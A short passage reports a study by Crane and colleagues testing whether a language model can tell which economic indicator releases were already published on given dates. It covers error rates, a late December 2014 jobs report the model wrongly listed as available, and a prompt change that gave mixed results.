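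Crane and colleagues also tested whether the model could identify which figures were out on a given date. For each day over 60 weeks from January 2014, they asked it ten times for the latest month available for 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of the days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named a month whose figure was still unpublished. For example, the US employment report for December 2014 came out unusually late, on 9 January 2015, but the model confidently listed it as available several days earlier.

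The opposite mistake, citing an old figure after a new one had come out, was more common. Crane and colleagues tried to correct it by telling the model to name a new release whenever it thought the release was more likely than not to be out. The answers became more accurate overall for construction spending but less accurate for consumer prices, where the model also named unpublished figures more often.
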